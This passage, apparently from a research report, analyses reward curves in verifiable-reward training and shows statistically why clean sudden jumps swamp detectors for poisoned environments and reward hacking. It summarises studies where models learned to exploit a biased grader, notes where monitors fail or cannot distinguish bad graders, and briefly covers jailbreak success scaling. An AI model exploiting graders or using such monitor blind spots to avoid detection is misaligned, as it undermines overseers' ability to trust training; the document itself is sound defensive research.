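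The measure is a weak predictor. For the programming problems, the researchers used a variant, the ratio of plain entropy over the first half of the response to entropy over the whole. It averaged 1.099 for problems about to gain a success and 1.071 for the rest. Given one random problem of each kind, the variant ranks them correctly about 61% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%), where guessing would give 50%. Even 61% may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the window after comparing three on the same data. The measure also needs token probabilities, which a plain reward log doesn't contain. Given these limits, a monitor could not use it to classify a jump as harmless in advance.

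### Problems gained and then lost

Over a longer run, many first successes disappear. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. They tested it on three benchmarks outside the training data, with 256 attempts per problem. Before this training, the model failed every attempt on 265 of the 976 benchmark problems.

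| Checkpoint | At least 1 success in 256 | At least 2 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 passes | 70 (26.4%) | 27 | 3 |
| After 20 passes | 38 (14.3%) | 17 | 3 |
| At any of six checkpoints | 134 (50.6%) | 64 | 11 |

Of the 265 problems, 134 were solvable at some checkpoint, but 96 of those had no success at the end. The trained model failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems that the untrained model had solved at least once.

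Chen and colleagues worked out how much of this could be chance. If a problem's true pass rate has not changed, each success is equally likely to fall in the earlier or the later test. For c successes in total, the probability that all of them fall in the later one is

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. With one success this is 50%, so a single success after 256 failures is hardly evidence of learning. With five it is about 3%. By that standard only 3 of the 70 early gains are clear, though 68 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which is harder to explain by luck. The losses are better supported. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes before training.

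At the end of training, only one of the 265 problems had ten or more successes, where ten is a pass rate of about 4%. So at most one problem could have gone from zero to mastery and stayed there, whereas in DELTA an entire family of problems did so. But the benchmark problems were not in the training set, and a model may well learn the problems it practises on more thoroughly. The figures also come from a single run.

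Another model showed the same early peak. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model every 30 steps during training, again with 256 attempts per problem. At the start, the model could not solve 81 problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions. It could solve 13 of these at step 30 but only 5 at step 300. Of the 594 problems it could solve at the start, it failed to solve 22 at step 30 and 61 at step 300.

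Wu and colleagues also compared finished models with their starting points, using at least 1,024 attempts per question in most cases. One finished model solved 48 questions that its starting point could not, but no longer solved 175 that its starting point could. That finished model's predecessor raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96% on a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, where its starting point already had some success. Wu and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes existing successes more reliable. Sun and colleagues offer DELTA as a counterexample and argue that the outcome depends on the reward, the mix of tasks and the training procedure. For a monitor, both results suggest that big rises from a low pass rate are ordinary, while rises from a true zero are rarer and depend more on the set-up.

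### Slips after mastery, and tasks that stay flat

A mastered task gives no training signal under GRPO, but updates from other tasks can still change how the model handles it. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tested how often this happens while training a model on questions about images. They counted a prompt as mastered once every rollout in its group passed, then retested it later. In 269 of 1,275 retests, about 21%, some rollouts failed.

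Sampling noise could produce most of that figure. With groups of eight attempts, the standard size in their experiments, a prompt with a constant pass rate of 97% would show at least one failure in 22% of re-checks. A controlled comparison gives better evidence of real forgetting. Qin and colleagues started from one checkpoint and brought mastered prompts back into training either at once or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The delayed group fell further behind as the delay grew longer. Both groups faced the same test, so noise doesn't explain a gap that grows with the delay.

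*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes models that trained only on hard problems and gradually forgot easy ones, even as they learned to solve more of the problems on which the untrained model had scored zero. Training on other tasks may cause drops as well as jumps in a clean task's reward curve.

The best data on stalls come from Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five times on the same 1,023 mathematics prompts, changing only the random seed. A separate test with 128 attempts per prompt identified 292 hard prompts, those with pass rates of 10% or less. In a typical run, about 144 of these, or 14% of all prompts, earned no reward at any point in training.

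The prompts that earned no reward varied between runs. The reported counts imply that 218 of the hard prompts earned no reward in at least one run, but only 64 earned none in all five. The other 154 had a flat curve under some seeds but not others. The model solved 116 of the 218 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts per prompt. Whether a prompt's curve stays flat therefore depends partly on chance, and a detector that flags permanent zeros would flag a different set of clean tasks in each run.

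Chakma and colleagues also re-examined a set of prompts that earlier researchers had called unlearnable because they sometimes earned reward but hardly improved. Mean reward on these prompts still rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for the prompts labelled learnable and 0.380 for the easy ones. These are group averages, which could hide jumps in single prompts. The model was far smaller than those in commercial use, and a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about a tenth of its answers in the main test.

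### Curves for separate environments

To estimate how often whole environments jump, one would want a separate curve for each environment in a single training run, but reports on large runs tend to describe the result as a whole. *Agent-World* (2026), for example, presents multi-environment reward curves for two Qwen3 models that learned to use software tools, and describes a steady rise across environments of different complexity. A steady overall rise could hide sudden jumps in single environments, just as an average over tasks can hide jumps in single tasks.

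Sun and colleagues come closest to publishing curves for separate environments, because each Manufactoria family works like an environment with several hundred tasks. The curves jump on HAS, jump and then collapse on REGEX, and stay flat on PREPEND. But they come from separate runs, so they don't show how the environments would behave if the model trained on all of them at once, which is how a laboratory would use them.

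### Laboratories choose tasks that can rise

Training tasks are not a random sample of possible tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted each task to have a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One reason is that a task with no successes may be impossible. A founder of a company that sells environments would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

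These rules are less reliable than they appear. A task with a true pass rate of 0.5% has a 27% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 47% chance in 128, so some tasks with near-zero pass rates will pass the check by luck. A task with a true pass rate of 2% will fail the 64-attempt version about 27% of the time.

Some buyers also want tasks with a 0% success rate. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, because those at 0% become learnable after some training. *LegoEnv* (2026) similarly trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 environments, most of which a stronger teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts. It also kept 220 that the teacher had never solved, to use for exploration. Research datasets lean towards hard material too. A smaller model had failed all four attempts at each image question that Qin and colleagues used.

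This kind of selection removes tasks that start near the top and have no room to jump, along with many impossible tasks, whose scores would stay flat. A larger share of the remaining tasks start low and can rise, so jumps should be more common among them than in an unfiltered collection.

However, a strict floor of 2–3% would remove the longest plateaus. In the toy model of GRPO from the previous section, with unlimited rollouts, a task that starts at a 2% success rate climbs fairly smoothly, taking about 8 units of time to reach 10% and another 11 to reach 90%. A task that starts at 0.01% takes about 195 units to reach 10% and the same 11 to reach 90%. By this calculation, tasks admitted at 0% and those that pass the floor by luck should account for most of the extreme curves. Tasks at 2% may still seem to jump if the monitor rarely gets data on them, since a group of 16 rollouts will usually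 contain no success at that rate.

Laboratories may also cut the curves short. Barber and Denain mention that they might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The log would then end during the rise or soon after it, so it would not show a final plateau or any later relapses. A detector trained on complete curves from research runs would be applied to these shorter curves.

### What share of clean tasks jumps?

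If a jump means a quick rise from near zero to a high pass rate, the reported share of tasks that jump ranges from almost none to almost all. Nearly every HAS puzzle jumped after the warm-up, and none did under plain GRPO with no preparation. Among held-out mathematics problems that started at zero, at most 0.4% showed a lasting gain. Zhu and colleagues report rates of 13% to 15%, but these are for first successes, so they can't be used as intermediate estimates of how often tasks jump.

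Chen and colleagues give a partial answer for the problems their model trained on. The share of these problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3% over the run. These figures don't show how many problems started near zero or how quickly each one improved, because a problem that climbed slowly from a 50% pass rate counts the same as one that jumped from zero.

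Averaging the studies would not help, because they count different events in different populations. The share depends on the model, the other tasks in the mixture, the length of the run and the rule for admitting tasks, and DELTA shows that changing the reward alone can move it from zero to nearly 100% on the same puzzles. A laboratory would have to measure its own rate, which would take considerable compute. The training run by Chen and colleagues used about 1.15 million rollouts. Testing all 7,500 training problems with 64 rollouts after each of the 20 passes would take 9.6 million, more than eight times as many. Testing a random sample of 5% of the problems would take 480,000.

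## Which quantities are heavy-tailed, and how heavy are the tails?

Jumps in pass rate cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, but a pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so no jump can exceed 1. Two related quantities have no upper limit: the waiting time before a task succeeds, and the size of a jump divided by the spread of the readings before it.

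If waiting times had an exponential tail, every further 100 attempts would cut the share of unsolved tasks by the same factor. The usual heavy-tailed alternative is a power law, in which the share still unsolved after t attempts is proportional to t^(−a). Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts the share by the same factor. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The average wait is infinite if a is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if a is 2 or less.

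### Waiting for a success when the model does not learn

For a single task with a fixed pass rate p, the chance of t failures in a row is (1 − p)^t, which falls exponentially. The heavy tail appears when tasks with different pass rates are pooled. Suppose the rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 in which a smaller a puts more tasks near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) averages (1 − p)^t over this distribution and gets

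P(no success in t attempts) = Γ(a+b) Γ(b+t) / (Γ(b) Γ(a+b+t)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large t this is close to a constant times t^(−a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the average pass rate is one third. About 9% of tasks are still unsolved after 100 attempts, and 0.9% after 10,000. If every task had a pass rate of exactly one third, the share still unsolved after 100 attempts would be (2/3)^100, which is practically zero. The average pass rate is the same in both cases, so the tail comes entirely from the variation in pass rates between tasks.

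After t attempts, most unsolved tasks have pass rates below roughly 1/t, and the share of tasks with pass rates that low is proportional to t^(−a). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same tail for any distribution of pass rates that follows a power law near zero, so the result doesn't require a Beta distribution.

The chance of success on the next attempt also falls as failures accumulate. After t failures, it is a/(a + b + t). In the example, that is 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.005% after 10,000, and the median further wait is about three times the wait so far.

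The rule for admitting tasks changes how heavy the tail is. If every task must have a pass rate of at least 2%, the tail is exponential, since at most 0.98^t of the tasks can still be unsolved after t attempts. That is 13% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 500. A looser rule, requiring at least one success in 64 attempts, leaves a power law but raises its exponent by exactly one, because a very hard task with pass rate p is admitted with probability of about 64p. In the example, the tail becomes t^(−1.5). About 2% of the admitted tasks would fail another 100 attempts, and 0.003% would fail another 10,000. The wait now has a finite mean but still has infinite variance.

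### Dividing a jump by a tiny spread

Monitoring systems often express a change in standard deviations of the earlier readings. This standard deviation is very small during a plateau, about √(p/16) for 16 rollouts per reading and a low pass rate p. A jump to a pass rate of 100% is therefore about 4/√p standard deviations, which is 40 for a task that started at 1% and 400 for one that started at 0.01%.

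If the share of tasks with pass rates below p is proportional to p^a, the share of such jumps larger than x standard deviations is proportional to x^(−2a). In the Beta(0.5, 1) example, if every task eventually jumps to mastery, about 4% of the jumps exceed 100 standard deviations and 0.4% exceed 1,000. A normal distribution would almost never produce a value beyond 10 standard deviations.

These figures use the true spread. A real log of a plateau may contain only zeros, which makes the measured spread zero and the ratio infinite. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum spread, but the largest ratios then depend on that minimum.

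### How learning changes the tail

When the model learns, the relevant wait is the escape time. In the one-task model, with starting pass rate p₀ and learning rate η, this is 1/(ηp₀) for plain policy gradient, 2/(η√p₀) for GRPO and ln(1/p₀)/η for an algorithm that maximises log p. A task is therefore still on its plateau at time t if p₀ is below 1/(ηt), 4/(ηt)² or e^(−ηt), respectively. If the share of tasks with starting pass rates below p₀ is proportional to p₀^a, the share still on the plateau at time t falls as t^(−a) for plain policy gradient, t^(−2a) for GRPO and e^(−aηt) for the algorithm that maximises log p.

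The table applies these formulas to the Beta(0.5, 1) example, with time in units of 1/η.

| Update rule | Tail | On plateau at t = 100 | At t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | t^(−0.5) | 10% | 1% |
| GRPO, unlimited rollouts | t^(−1) | 2% | 0.02% |
| Log p, unlimited rollouts | exponential | practically none | practically none |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | t^(−0.5) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Log p approximation, 16 rollouts | t^(−0.5) | 2.5% | 0.25% |

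With unlimited rollouts, waiting times on the same tasks have a heavy tail under one algorithm and a light tail under another. Plain policy gradient has the same tail exponent as a model that doesn't learn, because the wait is proportional to 1/p₀ in both cases.

The last two rows are closer to real training. With groups of 16, the escape times of very hard tasks are again proportional to 1/p₀, so the exponent returns to a. Compared with plain policy gradient, GRPO roughly halves the share of very long plateaus, and the log p approximation cuts it to a quarter. Under the log p approximation, quadrupling the group size to 64 would halve the share again. The extreme tail remains heavy under all of these changes.

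The one-task model also assumes that a task's pass rate never falls. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that this holds if each task has its own policy and the updates follow the exact gradient. The assumption can fail when tasks share solution strategies, because training moves probability towards strategies that work well on average. Suppose one strategy solves 60% of all tasks and another solves 10%, and the model initially uses them 90% and 10% of the time. After ten units of training time in Liu's equations, the model uses the second strategy only 0.07% of the time, so the pass rate on a task that only this strategy solves has fallen by a factor of more than 100. If it keeps falling exponentially, the expected number of future successes is finite, and the model may never solve the task again. Sharing strategies can therefore make the tail heavier than the table suggests,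 while practice on related easier tasks can make it lighter.

### Exponents from repeated sampling

Most of the evidence about a comes from sampling fixed models many times, rather than from waiting times in training. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 attempts by Pythia models, an older family of open models, at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of repeated failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power law. The paper proves that such a power law, with exponent b, arises if the density of pass rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

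The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Taken at face value, these exponents mean heavier tails than in the Beta(0.5, 1) example. But the negative logarithm of the success rate approximates the share of unsolved problems only when that share is small. The smallest model's fitted curve implies it solves only about 26% of problems within 10,000 attempts, so 0.19 is a doubtful estimate of the far tail. The largest model's curve implies 87%, which makes its exponent more credible.

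Heavy tails were not universal. The same researchers studied jailbreaking, in which a user tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies. Most models showed a power law, with exponents between 0.26 and 0.49. Llama 3 8B did not, because all 159 requests succeeded within the permitted attempts. The researchers suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because striking patterns attract more study. The tasks a laboratory buys may have a different spread of difficulty.

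The fitting method matters too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues sorted estimated pass rates into bins and fitted a curve to the counts in each bin. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), three of whom were on the earlier team, tested this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* by simulating 10,000 problems whose pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They found that the binned fit put too much weight near zero, and they recommend fitting a Beta distribution directly to each problem's number of successes and attempts.

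A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a log-log plot can give the wrong exponent for the tail. Suppose the share of unsolved tasks after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.02/k^0.2. Over the first 16 attempts, the curve resembles a power law with exponent 0.94, but between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, its exponent is about 0.26. The few tasks responsible for the heavy tail hardly affect the early part of the curve.

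### Pass rates before and after training

Training changes the distribution of pass rates. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a 360-million-parameter model on grade-school word problems for 50 epochs, with 128 rollouts per problem. GRPO and a form of plain policy gradient both pushed pass rates towards 0 and 1, while the paper's own method, which approximates log p, kept them spread out.

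On a separate test set, 59.9% of problems were unsolved after 16 attempts by the GRPO-trained model, 54.2% after 128 and 51.2% after 1,024. The implied power-law exponent falls from 0.05 over the first interval to 0.03 over the second, which suggests there is a group of problems that the model almost never solves. With the paper's method, the unsolved shares were 39.7%, 25.0% and 16.6%. The exponents are 0.22 and 0.20, so the tail is close to a power law, at least over this range.

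The second result is consistent with the exponential tail for log p in the table. The table describes how long training tasks take to escape while the model learns from them, whereas the second result comes from test problems outside the training data, attempted by a model that no longer changed between attempts.

*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the distribution of pass rates while training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Pass rates were concentrated in the lowest bins early on and later spread upwards. The plot can't establish a heavy tail, because that depends on the shape of the distribution below 12.5%, which the plot doesn't show, although the early concentration is consistent with one. The lowest possible reading was 12.5% because the researchers used eight rollouts per problem and recorded only groups with at least one success and one failure.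 A problem with a true pass rate of 1% would be recorded on only about 8% of its visits, usually as 12.5%.

### Two peaks can pass for a heavy tail

If 90% of tasks have a pass rate of 30% and the other 10% have a pass rate of 0.1%, about 12% are unsolved after 10 attempts, 9% after 100 and 3.7% after 1,000. A straight line through the first and last of these points on a log-log plot gives a power law with an exponent of about 0.26, which predicts that 2% will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true share is about 0.0005%, because the hard tasks all have the same pass rate, so the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. If the hard tasks were impossible, the curve would level off at 10%.

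Calculating the exponent separately for successive tenfold ranges is a useful check on the tail's shape. The exponent stays roughly constant for a power law, rises when an exponential cut-off begins, and falls towards zero when the remaining tasks are impossible. The check works only if the data extend far enough.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a fixed number of rollouts per task can't generally determine the tail exponent, even with unlimited tasks. They construct two populations of tasks that produce exactly the same distribution of success counts over 64 rollouts. In the first, pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). The second has a finite number of different pass rates (33 are enough, the lowest being about 0.13%), so its tail is exponential. After 10,000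 attempts, about one task in 10,000 is unsolved in the first population and fewer than one in ten million in the second. A training log with 16 rollouts per visit contains even less information about the tail.

Pass rates on real benchmarks can have a distribution with separate peaks. Singh and Singh reanalysed 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Of 127 grade-school problems, one had a pass rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. A single Beta distribution understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, because it could not represent one hard problem far from the rest. Of 140 competitive programming problems, the model never solved 87. Those 87 could be impossible or just very hard, because a problem with a pass rate of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of showing no success in 10,000 attempts.

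*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard tasks. The component with the smallest a eventually dominates the tail. The mixture is more flexible, but its far tail still depends on the assumed shape of the component nearest zero.

### Unfinished plateaus

Some tasks are still on their plateaus when a training run ends. We know only that their waiting times are longer than the run, and how an analyst treats these times affects the estimated exponent.

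Suppose that waits longer than 10 steps follow a power law with a = 0.5, and that training stops at step 100. About 32% of the tasks that waited at least 10 steps are then unfinished. The Hill estimator, the standard estimator of a, divides the number of tasks that waited at least 10 steps by the sum of ln(wait/10) over those tasks. If the analyst drops the unfinished tasks, the estimate is about 1.07, which wrongly suggests that the average wait is finite. Counting them as successes at step 100 gives 0.73. The analyst can recover 0.5 by including every task that waited at least 10 steps in the sum, with a wait of 100 for the unfinished ones, but counting only the finished tasks in the numerator. Extending the run to step 1,000 reduces the two wrong estimates to 0.67 and 0.56.

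The corrected estimate assumes the model would eventually solve every task. If 10% of the tasks in the example were impossible, the estimate would be 0.42 at step 100 and 0.39 at step 1,000, and would keep falling in longer runs. Real runs may contain impossible tasks. In later tests by Chakma and colleagues, the model solved only some of the prompts that had earned no reward in training. The correction also fails if engineers remove tasks because they look hopeless, since the removed tasks would have had longer waits than those that stayed.

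Tasks that share a skill may also leave their plateaus together. Nearly all the HAS puzzles in DELTA jumped within the same short stretch of training, so their waiting times were almost equal and had no heavy tail. Waiting times could still be heavy-tailed across families of tasks, but hundreds of waiting times from one family would then count as only about one independent observation.

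## How much do clean jumps raise a detector's false-positive rate?

No published study appears to have measured how often poison detectors in verifiable-reward training flag clean tasks because of their reward curves. Calculation can show how large the effect might be, and in the example below, clean jumps cut a detector's precision from 57% to about 3.5%. That result depends mainly on the share of clean tasks that jump, which varies greatly between the training runs measured so far.

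### The nearest measurements

The closest measurement comes from older kinds of reinforcement learning. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained agents on Atari games, simulated robots and small navigation puzzles, and ran six automatic detectors, each for a different kind of reward hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes (single attempts by an agent) and judged 21.3% of them to be hacked. Together the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

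These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. The detectors flagged about 375 of roughly 459 hacked episodes. At a precision of 78.4%, they must also have flagged about 103 of the 1,697 clean episodes. The precision looks respectable because hacking was so common. If the same detectors examined 10,000 episodes with only 20 hacked, they would catch about 16 and raise about 608 false alarms, so their precision would be 2.6%.

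A monitor limited to reward curves might do worse, since these detectors also used the agent's actions and a separate measure of the true objective. The detector for reward tampering relied mostly on reward statistics, including the number of changes larger than three standard deviations. It had the lowest precision of the six, at 72.1%.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors on logs from language-model training. They gave the grader, another language model, a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model they were training learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups. They tested the detectors only on those six runs, so they did not measure a false-positive rate on clean runs.

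But some alarms came far too early. In one run, exploitation began around step 460, but a coding agent based on Claude Haiku put the start at step 158 because the answers had grown longer. The simplest monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 training steps, missed three of the six runs. Giving them the scores as well didn't help.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) looks for shifts in the distribution of an agent's actions, rather than its rewards, to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Its results therefore can't show how well reward curves would work for detecting backdoors.

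### A task that never improves

The calculations from here on are illustrative. They assume that rollouts are independent, that each check uses 16 of them, and that the monitor raises an alarm when a reading is at least three standard deviations above the task's usual pass rate. If readings followed a normal distribution, 0.135% of checks would reach that threshold by chance, which is the nominal false-positive rate.

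Consider a clean task whose true pass rate stays at 1%. The standard deviation of a reading is √(0.01 × 0.99/16), or about 2.5 percentage points, which puts the threshold at about 8.5%. One success gives a reading of 6.25%, which is too low to trigger an alarm, but two successes give 12.5%. The probability of at least two successes is

1 − 0.99^16 − 16 × 0.01 × 0.99^15 ≈ 1.1%,

or about eight times the nominal rate. Over 200 checks, the task has an 89% chance of raising at least one alarm, compared with 24% at the nominal rate, even though the model has learned nothing.

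The normal distribution fits poorly here because readings near zero are lopsided. They can't fall below zero, and they rise in steps of 6.25 points. The false-positive rate therefore changes abruptly with the pass rate.

| True pass rate | Successes needed for an alarm | False alarms per check | At least one alarm in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.6% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 7.7% | almost 100% |
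| 1% | 2 | 1.1% | 89% |
| 30% | 11 | 0.16% | 27% |

A task with a 30% pass rate has a false-positive rate close to what the normal distribution predicts. The worst case in the table is the task with a 0.5% pass rate, where a single success triggers an alarm and successes are not especially rare.

An ordinary training log would contain far fewer checks of each task. With ten checks, the task at 1% has a 10% chance of a false alarm, compared with a nominal 1.3%.

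### When the measured spread is zero

The analysis so far assumes that the true pass rate is known. In practice, the monitor must estimate the usual level and spread from earlier readings, and a plateau provides very little information. If it uses the previous ten readings, then for the task with a 1% pass rate, all ten are zero about 20% of the time (0.99^160). The measured standard deviation is then also zero, so a single success triggers an alarm.

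A few extreme readings hardly affect the median or the median absolute deviation (MAD), so engineers often use them instead of the mean and standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance between the readings and their median. Shihab and colleagues treated scores more than three MADs from the median as suspicious.

On a plateau, the median-based method is worse. The median and the MAD are both zero whenever more than half of the earlier readings are zero. With ten readings, this happens about 99% of the time for the task with a 1% pass rate. The upper limit is then zero, so any success raises an alarm. These alarms occur on about 15% of checks, compared with 1.1% for a monitor given the true pass rate and using the standard deviation.

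Limits based on quartiles fail in the same way. Shihab and colleagues also flagged scores more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. If more than three quarters of the earlier readings are zero, the upper quartile and the interquartile range are both zero, so the rule again flags any success.

These methods are designed to ignore rare, extreme values, which is useful when such values are errors. On a plateau, though, the rare successes are the only evidence that the pass rate is above zero. This problem affects many tasks, because at any pass rate below about 4%, most readings of 16 rollouts will be zero. In the programming experiment by Zhu and colleagues, about 13% of the unsolved problems gained a success from one step to the next. A median-based detector with a history of zeros would have flagged all of them.

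### A clean jump

Suppose the model learns the task and its pass rate jumps from 1% to 90%. This rise of 89 percentage points is about 36 standard deviations, so it would exceed any ordinary threshold. The monitor would raise the alarm at the first reading after the jump.

At a pass rate of 45%, the standard deviation is about 12.4 points, so a rise to 60% scores only 1.2 and a rise to 90% scores 3.6. Two lucky successes on the task that never improved score 4.6, so the monitor would rank them as more unusual than a real doubling of the pass rate.

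A score of 36 is excellent evidence that the pass rate has changed, but it doesn't show why. Better statistics can reduce the false alarms caused by chance, but a clean jump is a real change, so any accurate test for change will detect it.

### Ten thousand environments

Suppose a laboratory trains on 10,000 environments, 20 of them poisoned, and its detector flags 18 of the 20. If the detector tests each environment once and has the nominal false-positive rate, it also flags about 13 of the 9,980 clean environments. Its precision is 18/31, or about 58%.

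If 5% of the clean environments jump and the detector flags all of them, it raises 499 false alarms, and its false-positive rate is 37 times the nominal rate. Precision falls to 18/517, or about 3.5%, so reviewers must investigate about 29 alarms for each poisoned environment they find.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| Share of clean environments flagged | False alarms | Precision |
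|---|---|---|
| 0.135% (nominal) | 13 | 57% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 5% | 499 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1,996 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4,990 | 0.4% |

Measured jump frequencies span more than this range, from at most 0.4% of initially unsolved held-out mathematics problems to nearly all the HAS puzzles in DELTA. These frequencies describe single tasks, so they apply most directly to environments with only one task.

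Even if the detector found all 20 poisoned environments, its precision would rise only to 3.9% if it still flagged 5% of the clean ones. If poison were more common, with 200 poisoned environments instead of 20, precision would be 27% at the original detection and false-positive rates.

The 57% figure assumes a single check per environment. If the detector made 200 checks at the nominal rate, about 24% of clean environments would raise at least one alarm even if none of them jumped. That would produce more than 2,300 false alarms and reduce precision to below 1%. A monitor that checks often therefore has to correct for the number of checks as well as for jumps.

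### Why a higher threshold helps little

A higher threshold does reduce alarms caused by chance. At five standard deviations, the task with a constant 1% pass rate needs three successes to raise an alarm. This happens on about 0.05% of checks, down from 1.1%.

Clean jumps score far above any such threshold. A jump to a 90% pass rate scores about 36 standard deviations when the starting rate is 1%, 16 when it is 5%, and 11 when it is 10%. A threshold of ten standard deviations would still flag all three.

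It would, however, stop the detector from flagging many other tasks. The highest possible score for a task that starts at pass rate p is

4√((1 − p)/p),

which it reaches by rising to 100%. With a threshold of ten, the detector can never flag a rise in a task that starts above about 14%. With a threshold of 36, that limit falls to about 1.2%. A poisoned task could then go from 20% to 100% without an alarm, while a clean jump from 0.1% to 90% would still trigger one.

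The heavy tail of the scores also makes raising the threshold less effective. If the scores were normally distributed, doubling the threshold from three to six standard deviations would cut false alarms by a factor of more than a million. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example from the previous section, where every task eventually jumps to mastery, doubling a high threshold only halves the share of jumps above it.

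A higher threshold can even reduce precision. If the detector still flagged all 499 clean jumps but caught only nine poisoned environments instead of 18, precision would fall from 3.5% to 1.8%. Raising the threshold improves precision only if it removes a larger share of false alarms than of correct ones. For half of all alarms to be correct, the detector must be about 500 times as likely to flag a poisoned environment as a clean one. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate is only 18 times as likely to do so.

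Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise their detectors' precision to 85–90% but lower the share of hacked episodes caught to 65–70%. Even at 90% precision, the implied false-positive rate is about 2%. At that rate, if 20 of 10,000 episodes were hacked, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

Combining several readings has a similar limitation. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) detected changes in a trained agent's surroundings sooner when they kept a running total of anomaly scores instead of judging each step separately. For reward curves, combining readings would filter out many lucky successes, since the task at 1% exceeds the three-standard-deviation threshold on two given consecutive checks only about 0.012% of the time. But a model usually keeps its high pass rate on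 a task it has mastered, so the running total for a clean jump would continue to grow.

In some cases, no analysis of the training log can help. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) compare two situations with the same prompts, grader, starting model and training algorithm. In one, every answer the grader accepts is correct, while in the other some accepted answers are wrong. The rewards are the same either way, so training produces the same distribution of logs. A monitor that uses only the log therefore raises alarms equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-positive rate. In the example with 10,000 environments, such a monitor would have a precision of 0.2%.

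This theorem compares two situations that differ only in which accepted answers are correct. In a real collection, tasks with bad graders may also differ from sound tasks in ways that affect their reward curves, so a detector could still do better than chance, given evidence about those differences.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms in computer security

Computer security has faced the same problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If a detector catches both and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only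 2% of its alarms are correct. The base-rate fallacy is to treat 1 in 1,000 as a low rate without considering how rare intrusions are.

In the reward-curve example, poison is 100 times as common as intrusions are in Axelsson's network, so a higher false-positive rate is acceptable. At a rate of about 0.2%, roughly half of the detector's alarms would be correct. If it flags 5% of clean environments, its false-positive rate is about 25 times too high for that.

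Axelsson compared the network's requirement with published tests of real detectors. Some came close, including some that search for patterns from known attacks, although pattern-based detectors were much worse at finding new attacks. Anomaly detectors flag whatever looks unusual, as a monitor for unusual reward curves does. The ones in these tests all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

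More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people still lacked a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate means. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They traced the excess to the base-rate fallacy but still preferred to have analysts sort through the extra alarms, because stricter settings could miss real attacks.

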